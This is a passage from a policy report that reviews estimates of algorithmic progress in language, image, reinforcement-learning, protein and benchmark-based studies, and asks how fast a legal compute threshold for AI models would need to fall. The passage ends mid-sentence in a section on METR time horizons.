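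The starting year matters just as much in Forethought's estimate, which uses the study's first version to get a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, a halving time of about 7 months. Counting the same gain from 2012 would give a halving time of almost 11 months. Both starting points are defensible, since LSTMs were available in 2012 and remained the standard design until 2017.

The compute level matters even more. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain since 2012 could be only about 20-fold, a halving time of 30 months. This is slower than the improvement in hardware, which they put at 32-fold over ten years. In a similar comparison by Forethought, moving to 10^18 FLOP reduces the 2017–2025 gain from 21,400-fold to 155-fold and lengthens the halving time from 7 months to 13.

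### Why a law would have to name a compute level and a baseline

An example with invented numbers shows how one innovation can produce several rates of progress. Suppose developers switch from method A to method B in year 0, and nobody invents anything afterwards. At 10^20 FLOP, A needs twice as much compute as B for the same result, and this ratio doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Developers increase the compute of their largest training run tenfold every year.

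| Year | Largest run, using B (FLOP) | Compute A would need for the same result (FLOP) | Gain over A | Gain over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 2 × 10^20 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 10^21 | 4 × 10^21 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 10^22 | 8 × 10^22 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 16 | 1 |

Three correct measurements can give different pictures of progress, depending on what is compared. Comparing the largest runs with A shows efficiency doubling every year, while comparing them with B shows no progress. Comparing A and B only at 10^20 FLOP shows a single twofold gain in year 0 and nothing after that.

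Suppose that in year 3 a legislature sets a threshold of 10^23 FLOP to cover models as capable as the largest ones, and halves it every year on the first researcher's advice. By year 6 the threshold is 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers still need 10^23 FLOP to reach that capability, so the law also covers much weaker models trained with as little as an eighth of that compute.

Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a sequence of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

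The sensible baseline for a legal schedule is the methods developers use when the threshold takes effect. Nobody would train an LSTM with 10^25 FLOP today, so its poor performance at that scale is irrelevant to how fast the threshold should fall from now on. Developers have also already made both of the large switches in the study. Without them, the remaining 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is about 9% a year, a halving time of around eight years. Comparing this with the faster rate shows how much those two switches contributed. But it is too low to use as a forecast, because it assumes no further change as important as the Transformer and leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data.

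Progress should be measured at a compute level close to the threshold, so that level has to change as the threshold falls. If a future method saved a factor of 4 at 10^26 FLOP, and its saving grew with compute as quickly as the Transformer's did, it would save a factor of only 1.6 at 10^25 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP it would be worse than the method it replaced. A threshold lowered at the rate measured in the largest runs would then fall too fast. Forethought similarly concludes that, if most progress depends on scale, a proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP on training runs would lose its effect more slowly than the drafters assumed.

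Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect faster progress at small scales. Developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were making their runs larger and had little reason to look for anything else. If compute were limited, they might look for methods that get more out of smaller runs, as some university researchers already do. A legal threshold could create the same incentive for any company that wanted to stay below it.

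### How much of the gain comes from data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training datasets. Loss is a poor measure for comparing datasets because a model predicts a test text better when its training data resembles that text. Gundlach and colleagues took their factor of 3 from a comparison by other researchers, which found that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. Those researchers claimed a factor of 10 for their own new dataset.

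Patel and Han tested this directly in experiments published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. To avoid the problem with loss, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

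At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. As in the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain. The product is 44-fold, but changing both together gave only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Annual factor | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
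| Gundlach and colleagues, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 | 11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 20 | 1.3 | 30 |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data together | 2019–2025 | 15 | 1.57 | 18 |
| Patel and Han, data only | 2019–2025 | 12.0 | 1.51 | 20 |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 2019–2025 | 3.7 | 1.24 | 38 |

Patel and Han expect the balance to be different in large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a great deal when developers remove poor text. A large model can absorb more text of every quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large compute budget would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger, less filtered dataset. Forethought cites a separate study that found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

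Improvements to recipes, on the other hand, may matter more in large runs. Patel and Han think the main benefit of these improvements has been to make large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small experiment captures almost none of this benefit. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data, data written by paid experts and better tokenisation, and they caution that a different choice of recipes, datasets or tests would have changed the numbers. Their 18-month figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for open methods in small runs, but weak evidence about progress near 10^25 FLOP.

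Arguments from outside these experiments give some support to a large role for data. In August 2025, Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that a model of GPT-4's size trained on data like GPT-3's would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, even with as much text, though nobody is known to have trained such a model. Ho adds that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need larger runs.

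A more concrete case is nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares its training cost of $73 with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay offers one plausible breakdown of this 600-fold fall into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that makes better use of the chips and 8 from better data. A compute threshold is measured in operations, so only the gains from algorithms and data would be relevant to indexing it. Together they reduce the compute needed 40-fold over the seven years, which means it halved about every 16 months.

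That breakdown is an informed guess, and other researchers describe a similar fall quite differently. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and they attribute this to algorithmic progress. That would be a halving time of about 9 months. But faster chips also shorten training time, so it is not the same as a count of operations.

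### Whether a legal index should count data gains

The case for counting data gains is strong when a law targets a particular capability. A dangerous model built with a tenth of the compute is equally dangerous whether the saving came from better training text or a new architecture. Based on Patel and Han's results, an index that left out data gains would halve the threshold every 38 months instead of every 18. After three years, the threshold would be at 52% of its original level, compared with 26% if the index included them.

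Some gains from better data move compute to another model. Ho points out that researchers usually count only the smaller model's training compute when they measure distillation, so the method appears to save an enormous amount. If a law also counts the operations used to generate synthetic data, as the EU Act's recital provides, the developer's total falls by less. An index based on the researchers' figure would then lower the threshold to reflect savings that don't appear in that total. If the law counts data-generation compute toward the threshold, the drafters would need to count it in the efficiency estimate too.

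Data gains are also uneven across tasks and companies. Text that resembles school exams will improve a model's multiple-choice scores more than its ability to find software flaws, so the rate in Patel and Han's experiments may not apply to the capability a legislature has in mind. Expert-written data is expensive and private, and a company that buys it gains an advantage others cannot copy from a published paper. Filtering also cannot keep producing gains indefinitely, because most of the datasets Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages. These are reasons to measure data gains separately and review them often, rather than to leave them out.

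### Comparing each year's methods with the last

A regulator could keep the baseline current by comparing each year's new methods with those of the previous year and multiplying the yearly results. Davidson argues that scale dependence has only a small effect on such measurements. Compute does not grow much in a few months, so little of the measured gain can come from using an existing method in a larger run. Davidson guesses that AI companies already measure progress in roughly this way. Davidson's post is about whether AI research could accelerate while compute stays fixed, but a legal index needs the same correction.

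Davidson illustrates the point with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company tests its 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, so the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

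Even this modest correction would matter because the schedule compounds. The threshold would halve about every 7 months at a factor of 3.3 a year, and about every 9 months at the corrected 2.5. After three years, the corrected threshold would be more than twice as high as the other. These numbers are made up, so the real correction could be larger or smaller. Davidson calls on companies to publish the data that would settle it.

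Annual comparisons made only in companies' largest runs would also fail to measure gains at the threshold's compute level. With Davidson's numbers, the largest run would grow from 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in three years, while a threshold that started at 10^25 and followed the corrected rate would fall to about 6 × 10^23. The index would then depend on gains measured in runs over 400 times larger than those at the threshold. A regulator could instead require companies to run each year's comparison at that year's threshold. These tests would cost far less than a frontier training run, and outside researchers could repeat them using published methods.

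## Estimates for image recognition and other kinds of model

A law that covers every kind of AI model also applies to models that do not work mainly with text. Researchers measured algorithmic progress in image recognition before language, using both approaches described so far: retraining old and new designs, and fitting a curve to published results. The two image studies' estimates of the halving time differ by a factor of almost two.

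### Retraining image models to match AlexNet

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, set off the current wave of interest in the field with its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to do equally well. They trained open-source versions of about 15 designs on the same 1.28 million images and counted the training operations each needed to include the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time, as their AlexNet did.

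AlexNet needed 90 passes through the images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of images cancels out, so the gain is

(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

A 44-fold gain is log2(44), or about 5.46, halvings. Over the 84 months from 2012 to 2019, that is one halving every 15.4 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report. The gain is about 1.7-fold per year.

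The result depends somewhat on how the researchers trained each model. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have cut the gain to 30-fold, a halving time of about 17 months. For the newer designs, a smoother learning-rate schedule often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. More tuning might have raised it further, since developers had built those designs to reach much higher accuracy than AlexNet's. The count also leaves out the automated search that produced EfficientNet's design.

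Hernandez and Brown made rougher estimates for other tasks.

| Task and performance level | Gain | Period | Reported halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, AlexNet (2012) | 44-fold | 7 years | 16 months |
| Image recognition, ResNet-50 (2015) | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation, Seq2Seq (2014) | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation, GNMT (2016) | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
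| Go, AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five (2019) | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The ResNet-50 figure is less precise than it appears, because a tenfold gain over four years implies a doubling about every 14 months. The Go and Dota 2 figures each come from one research group improving its own system over a short time, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing them with the others. Rates differ even when the games are excluded, since translation improved more than twice as fast as image recognition. Hernandez and Brown also chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and shown clear progress, and they leave open whether the rates apply to other tasks.

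### Fitting a curve to published image results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published ImageNet results instead. Their equation treats accuracy as the product of two terms, each between 0 and 1. One rises with effective compute and the other with effective data. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute is

C = α1 + α_year × (Y − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

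where Y is the year of publication. A year of better methods adds α_year to C, and a doubling of compute adds α_compute × ln 2. The halving time in years is therefore ln 2 × α_compute / α_year. With their central estimates of 0.154 and 0.159, this comes to 0.67 years, or about 8 months.

The headline estimate of the halving time for compute requirements, averaged across resampled datasets, is 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 per year, with a range from 1.4 to 10. The interval is wide partly because quite different parameter values fit the data almost equally well, and a different solution fit some of the resampled datasets better.

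### Why the image studies disagree

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the difference. The first is that Hernandez and Brown chose an easy accuracy target. Older designs need only a little more compute than newer ones to reach a low accuracy, but may need enormously more to match a recent record, so an easy target makes newer methods look less valuable. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model, the halving time is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy on a single guess, 6.7 months at 80% and 0.67 months at 88%, which was close to the best result at the time. A halving time of 0.67 months would mean a 250,000-fold gain every year, so a regulator should not tie an index to a score near the current record.

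But the easy target cannot explain most of the gap. AlexNet's single-guess accuracy was about 63%, and at that level the fitted model still gives less than 8 months, which is less than half of what Hernandez and Brown measured.

The second, less convincing reason is that modern software makes old designs look better when retrained than they originally were. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster software library runs the same number of operations in less time. However, their version of AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original, which would have made progress look somewhat slower.

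Differences in scale and data probably matter more. Hernandez and Brown trained every design on the same images and stopped at AlexNet's accuracy, so all their runs were small. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's original training at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, about a twenty-millionth of the EU threshold. Their own data included much larger models, some trained on far larger image collections, and their regression estimated the effect of the extra data separately. Some newer designs, such as Transformers for images, perform poorly in tiny runs and well in large ones. The regression can capture these gains at scale, which a test at AlexNet's level misses. Gundlach and colleagues later found the same kind of scale dependence in language models.

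Erdil and Besiroglu also excluded designs found by automated search, such as EfficientNet. This makes little difference to the comparison, because the best earlier design in Hernandez and Brown's tests had already achieved a 25-fold gain by 2018, which implies a halving time of about 15 to 16 months.

The two results are statistically compatible, since 16 months is well inside the regression's interval. The regression may also have the selection bias that Whitfill identified in the language study. Hernandez and Brown avoided this bias by running the training themselves, but at a scale far below any legal threshold.

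### Reinforcement learning, measured in samples

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, studied programs that learn by trial and error to play Atari games or control simulated bodies. These programs learn from scratch, unlike language models trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining. Dorner used training curves from published papers to find how many samples, or steps of experience, each method needed to reach a fixed score.

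The number of samples needed to reach a given score on Atari halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score. For simulated bodies, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images. Ho and colleagues summarise the study as giving 5 to 18 months, but its full range is 4 to 24 months.

None of these figures is a halving time for compute. Many of the methods save samples by doing more computation on each one. Dorner cites a case in which compute per sample rose 32-fold while the number of samples needed fell by more than a factor of 10. If the saving were exactly tenfold, total compute would have roughly tripled. Dorner considers that case extreme and the usual increase much smaller, but did not measure compute, so the study cannot provide a rate for a compute threshold.

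The trends also cannot continue for long. On one simulated walking task, the fitted line implied that a program would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. Dorner thinks this is almost certainly impossible.

### Biological models and the 10^23 threshold

Some models learn from biological sequences, such as the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. These models can help design medicines, and might also help someone design a pathogen. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a separate one of 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data".

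Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, that exceeded the lower threshold sixfold, and more than a dozen others within a factor of 10 of it. The paper also found a gap in the order's coverage, because the lower threshold applies only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP could include every known protein sequence, about 1.4 trillion tokens, as a minority of its training data. Neither threshold would cover that model, yet it might match or outperform smaller models that the order did cover.

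Nobody appears to have published a halving time for biological models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. A drafter could easily mistake this for a rate of algorithmic progress, but it measures growth in the compute developers use, not in how efficiently they use it.

A few individual comparisons exist, and they show how little a single pair of models reveals:

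- **AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1.** Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures, came out six months after AlphaFold 3 with comparable abilities and a quarter of the training compute, according to Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*. Taken as a trend, that would be a halving every three months.
- **ProtBERT and ProtModernBERT.** Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026), in *ProtModernBERT*, roughly matched ProtBERT, a protein model from about five years earlier, with 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 6.0 × 10^21. That would be a halving about every 18 months.
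- **ESM2 and ProtModernBERT.** ESM2-150M, from 2022, used about 9 × 10^20 FLOP and usually scored higher than ProtModernBERT. Measured from ESM2, the newer model shows no clear progress.

Older protein models may also make a poor baseline. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) reports that a model with 35 million parameters reached a perplexity comparable to that of models with 15 billion and 100 billion. If the earlier models were much too large, correcting their size would save a great deal of compute once rather than every year.

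Compute may not be the right thing to regulate for biological models. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold for a specific domain makes sense only if more compute reliably brings more capability in that domain, and they are unsure whether this holds in biology. They add that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them could cover a great many developers. Epoch AI collected 1,196 recent models and concluded in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* that the amount and quality of data seem to limit progress more than compute does.

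### One rate, several rates or a rate for language alone

A single rate for all models is the easiest to apply, even to a model that handles both text and images, because all of a model's training operations count towards one total. The central estimates for language and images are close, at about 8 and 9 months, but this is weak evidence for a single rate because both intervals are wide and the image figure is for labelling photographs. None of the studies above measured progress in a model that handles both text and images.

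Applying a single rate to all models could do harm in biology. If the 10^23 FLOP threshold halved every eight months, it would fall to about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP after three years, which is less than the compute used for ProtBERT, an old and freely available model. Much of the new burden would fall on universities, which produce most of the biological models in Epoch AI's collection, and there is no measured evidence that models of that size would have become more dangerous.

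Separate rates for each domain would avoid applying an estimate for language models to protein models, but they create a problem for mixed models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP on text and the same amount on images. The total exceeds a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but neither part does, so a law that tested each part separately would not cover the model. A law that classified the model by its main type of data would repeat the gap in the executive order, and developers could adjust the mix to get the more lenient threshold.

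A separate image rate would also add little accuracy, because the two image estimates differ from each other far more than Erdil and Besiroglu's differs from the language estimate. After three years, a threshold would stand at 4% of its starting level with the language estimate's eight-month halving time, 6% with Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months, and 21% with Hernandez and Brown's sixteen. Biology models cannot have a separate rate for now because there is no estimate to use.

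The remaining option is to lower the threshold only for language models, at a rate estimated for them, and keep fixed thresholds for everything else. A model that takes images as input and produces text would count as a language model, and all its training compute would count towards the total. If methods for images improve more slowly than methods for text, the threshold would fall somewhat too fast for such a model. This is a smaller problem than the loophole that separate rates would create.

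The law would need a clear test of what counts as a language model. The European Commission's guidelines offer a starting point. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*). A drafter who wanted a language-only index would have to leave out models that produce only images or video.

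Under the same guidelines, ESM3, a family of protein models whose largest version took about 10^24 FLOP to train, appears to fall outside the general-purpose class. Lowering the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, however quickly, would therefore not bring ESM3 under the systemic-risk rules. Qureshi and colleagues think the Act should cover such models, but that would require changing the definition or its interpretation.

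A fixed biological threshold would still become outdated if methods improved. Regulators could update it through regular reviews if they had better evidence. They could pay for a study like Hernandez and Brown's that retrains protein models from different years until each reaches the same score on the same tests. The final training run for ProtModernBERT took 20 hours on 96 A100 chips, so a study at that scale would be affordable. It would also need to vary the training data, because biological models seem to depend heavily on it.

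## Estimates based on benchmark scores

Most of the language estimates so far are based on how well a model predicts text. Benchmark scores come closer to measuring what legislators care about, and they also reflect improvements that developers make after pretraining.

A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend, because it cannot distinguish between models that all score near the bottom or all near the top. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU when researchers published the test in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% by answering correctly, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

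### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many short-lived benchmarks into one long-running measure. The researchers were from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the work. They published their code, so others can repeat the analysis.

They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

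score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, for example, models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 should score about 5%, 50% and 95%.

The fit can place two models on the same scale even if they share no benchmark, as long as each shares one with some third model. The team used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three or fewer results, and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and the team set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

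On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version with different units, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a score of 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, with an interval of about 151.5 to 158.4, and finds that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model, which it says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates (*Our latest work*).

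A single number leaves out differences between kinds of ability. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Still, the scale predicts most scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

### From capability scores to a sixfold annual gain

To separate better methods from extra compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

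C = k × ln F + q

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and q is the quality of the developer's methods and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δq/k).

They estimated k from three families of models that Meta released: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each has four models of different sizes, which Meta trained in much the same way, so differences in capability within a family should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, the team calculated q for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. The annual factor is therefore

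e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

which they round to 6. That is a halving time of about 4.6 months.

The result fits what is known about compute growth. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, which leaves about 0.25 units a year attributable to extra compute. With k at 0.168, that would take about 4.5 times as much compute each year, close to the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler reported.

Because Meta's methods barely vary within a model family, estimating k this way also avoids much of the selection bias that Whitfill found in the 2024 study of pretraining. However, the k applied to every developer then comes from twelve models made by one company, and the three families give different values.

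| Family used to estimate k | k | Annual factor | 95% interval | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 | 2 to 10 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 to 10 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7 to 50 | 2.8 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 4.6 |

A small change in k changes the estimate a lot because it has two effects. When k is low, compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the observed improvement, and each unit of that improvement is equivalent to more compute. The team is suspicious of the low k from LLaMA 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without that family, the estimate would be about 4 or 5.

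The range of 1 to 50 runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound across different families' intervals, so a law should not describe it as a 95% interval for the sixfold figure. A threshold indexed to 1 would never fall, and one indexed to 50 would halve about every two months.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models. The sixfold figure describes models that set new records for capability. For the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the central estimate was ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to fortyfold. The ninefold figure is more relevant to a legislature that wants the threshold to follow the most efficient developer.

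Both figures are based on the assumption that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues say that the gain might be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this, which is a serious gap given the experiments with recurrent networks and Transformers.

### Other ways to calculate the rate from the same data

When the team estimated k across all models with known compute instead of within families, k rose to 0.22 and the annual factor fell to 2.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5). This factor is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through all of them counts some of the gain from methods as a gain from compute. A single regression on compute and release date also had difficulty separating the two effects, but it gave a factor of about 20, with an interval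 from 7 to 40.

In a more direct check, also in the appendix, the team divided the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they took the first model with a compute estimate, then looked for later models that reached the band with less compute than any earlier model in it. They fitted a trend line in each band where at least three models qualified.

In the ten bands with enough data, the compute required fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The two highest results, 300 and 400, come from overlapping bands, so they are not independent evidence of extremely fast progress. In a companion check, the team held compute roughly constant and found that capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year. With k at 0.168, that gain would be equivalent to using about 11 times the compute.

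Ho, Denain and colleagues trust these direct checks less than their main method, and give an example of how they can mislead. About a month after xAI released Grok 4, OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed similarly but used about a fifth of the training compute. The comparison mostly shows that the two companies differed in efficiency, but treating it as a trend would imply a gain of more than 200-million-fold in a year.

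### Tracking the least compute for each score

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The 60-fold estimate comes from an analysis Scher published in December 2025. The paper concludes that a threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

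Scher's method resembles the direct check. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models dating from March 2023 to September 2025. For each score level from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, Scher recorded the least compute that any developer had yet used to reach it. A line through these records gives the annual rate of decline in the compute needed to reach a given score.

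Twelve levels had at least two records. Their median decline was 16-fold a year, a halving time of 3 months. Scher also calculated a mean on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to levels with better data. This weighted mean was 57-fold a year, which Scher rounds to 60, a halving time of about 2 months. Without weights, the same twelve results average about 30-fold.

The individual results varied enormously:

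- At a score of 50, compute fell at a rate of only 2.1-fold a year, but this comes from two models released five weeks apart.
- At a score of 45, it fell at a rate of about 30,000-fold a year, based on six records in less than seven months.

Without the level at 45, the headline weighted mean would fall from 57 to about 25, while the median would hardly change. The median is therefore the better summary of Scher's data.

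The starting compute for some of the lower levels is also too high. GPT-4 scored about 21 and was the first model in the dataset to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had probably passed the lowest of these levels earlier with much less compute, but they had no compute estimate or no score. Starting from GPT-4 therefore makes the later fall in compute look steeper than it was. Scher gave the two lowest levels less weight for this reason.

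Scher compared two open models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute instead of 8.6 × 10^24. It came out seven and a half months later, so the annual rate would be at least 47-fold. But it was a reasoning model, and it produced about seven times as many tokens to answer the same benchmark questions. Extra computation during use therefore offset part of the saving in training compute.

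Scher's own forecast is more cautious than the 60-fold figure. Taking earlier research into account, Scher expected a 20-fold decline over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. That corresponds to a halving time of 2.8 months, with an interval of about 1.6 to 12 months. Scher also made a testable prediction that by 29 September 2026, some model would score 65 after training with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A year earlier, the least training compute used to reach that score was 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

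### The dispute over inefficient starting points

One critic objected that Scher's result depended heavily on a few inefficiently trained models. Meta and xAI are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, almost any competent developer can soon match it with far less compute. For instance, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI released Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in the same range with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, even though nobody had invented a much better training method in that week.

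Scher responded by removing the record-setting models one at a time. Without Grok 3, compute at the level of 45 still fell by about 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. Excluding both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted mean to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Scher also noted that the levels of 30, 35 and 40, which neither model affected, showed declines of 16-fold to 26-fold.

The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the method unreliable because its results varied widely and seemed sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. The critic also thought Scher's numbers were too high as estimates of catch-up progress, since developers of newer models may have trained more heavily for the tests and newer models more often use reasoning. Even so, the critic and Scher ended up fairly close. The critic agreed that 3-fold a year was too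 low, and predicted a record of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for Scher's test case, a 13-fold decline.

Catching up with Grok or Llama may be a different process from catching up with the more efficient GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and this is the most useful part of the objection for a legal schedule. If legislators set the initial threshold at the compute used to train an inefficient model, it will be too high from the first day, because better developers can already reach the same capability with much less. Lowering the initial threshold would fix that. If legislators instead included the gap in the annual rate of decline, they would repeat a one-time correction every year.

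### Catch-up progress and distillation

Scher directly measures catch-up progress, which is the rate a threshold for a fixed capability needs to follow. In their main method, Ho, Denain and colleagues instead estimate how much algorithmic improvements helped developers extend the frontier, and assume the same gain applies at lower capabilities.

Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the capability is possible and may know how the first developer achieved it. They can also use distillation, training a smaller model on text that a stronger model produced.

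Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because they wanted to relate a model's capability to its own training run. Scher argues that excluding them makes little sense when estimating catch-up, since developers will by default use existing models to train new ones. Scher is right for a threshold that counts only each model's own training compute, because an index that ignored distillation would let dangerous distilled models fall below the threshold.

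However, distillation does not help anyone reach a capability for the first time. It also requires access to a stronger model, which companies can restrict. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. If leading companies kept their best models private, catch-up would probably slow, and a threshold indexed to the earlier rate would then fall too fast.

Nobody has measured how much of the catch-up rate comes from distillation. When Ho, Denain and colleagues put distilled models back in, the annual factor was about 5 instead of 6. This does not show that distillation saves little, because companies often don't disclose its use. The team notes that even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model, could be partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Some large savings don't need distillation. A comment in an online debate about algorithmic progress, *I believe open data pretty strongly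 contradicts your claims*, compares model families on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and finds a compute saving of more than tenfold without distillation or synthetic data.

A legislature could deal with distillation separately by covering any model, regardless of its training compute, that was trained largely on the output of a covered model. It could then lower the general threshold more slowly. Developers would have to disclose which models they had used to generate training data.

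### Cross-checks from task length and prices

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by time horizon: the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 this doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the trend to estimate algorithmic progress. If Y is the time horizon, C training compute and A the efficiency gained from better algorithms, then in their model

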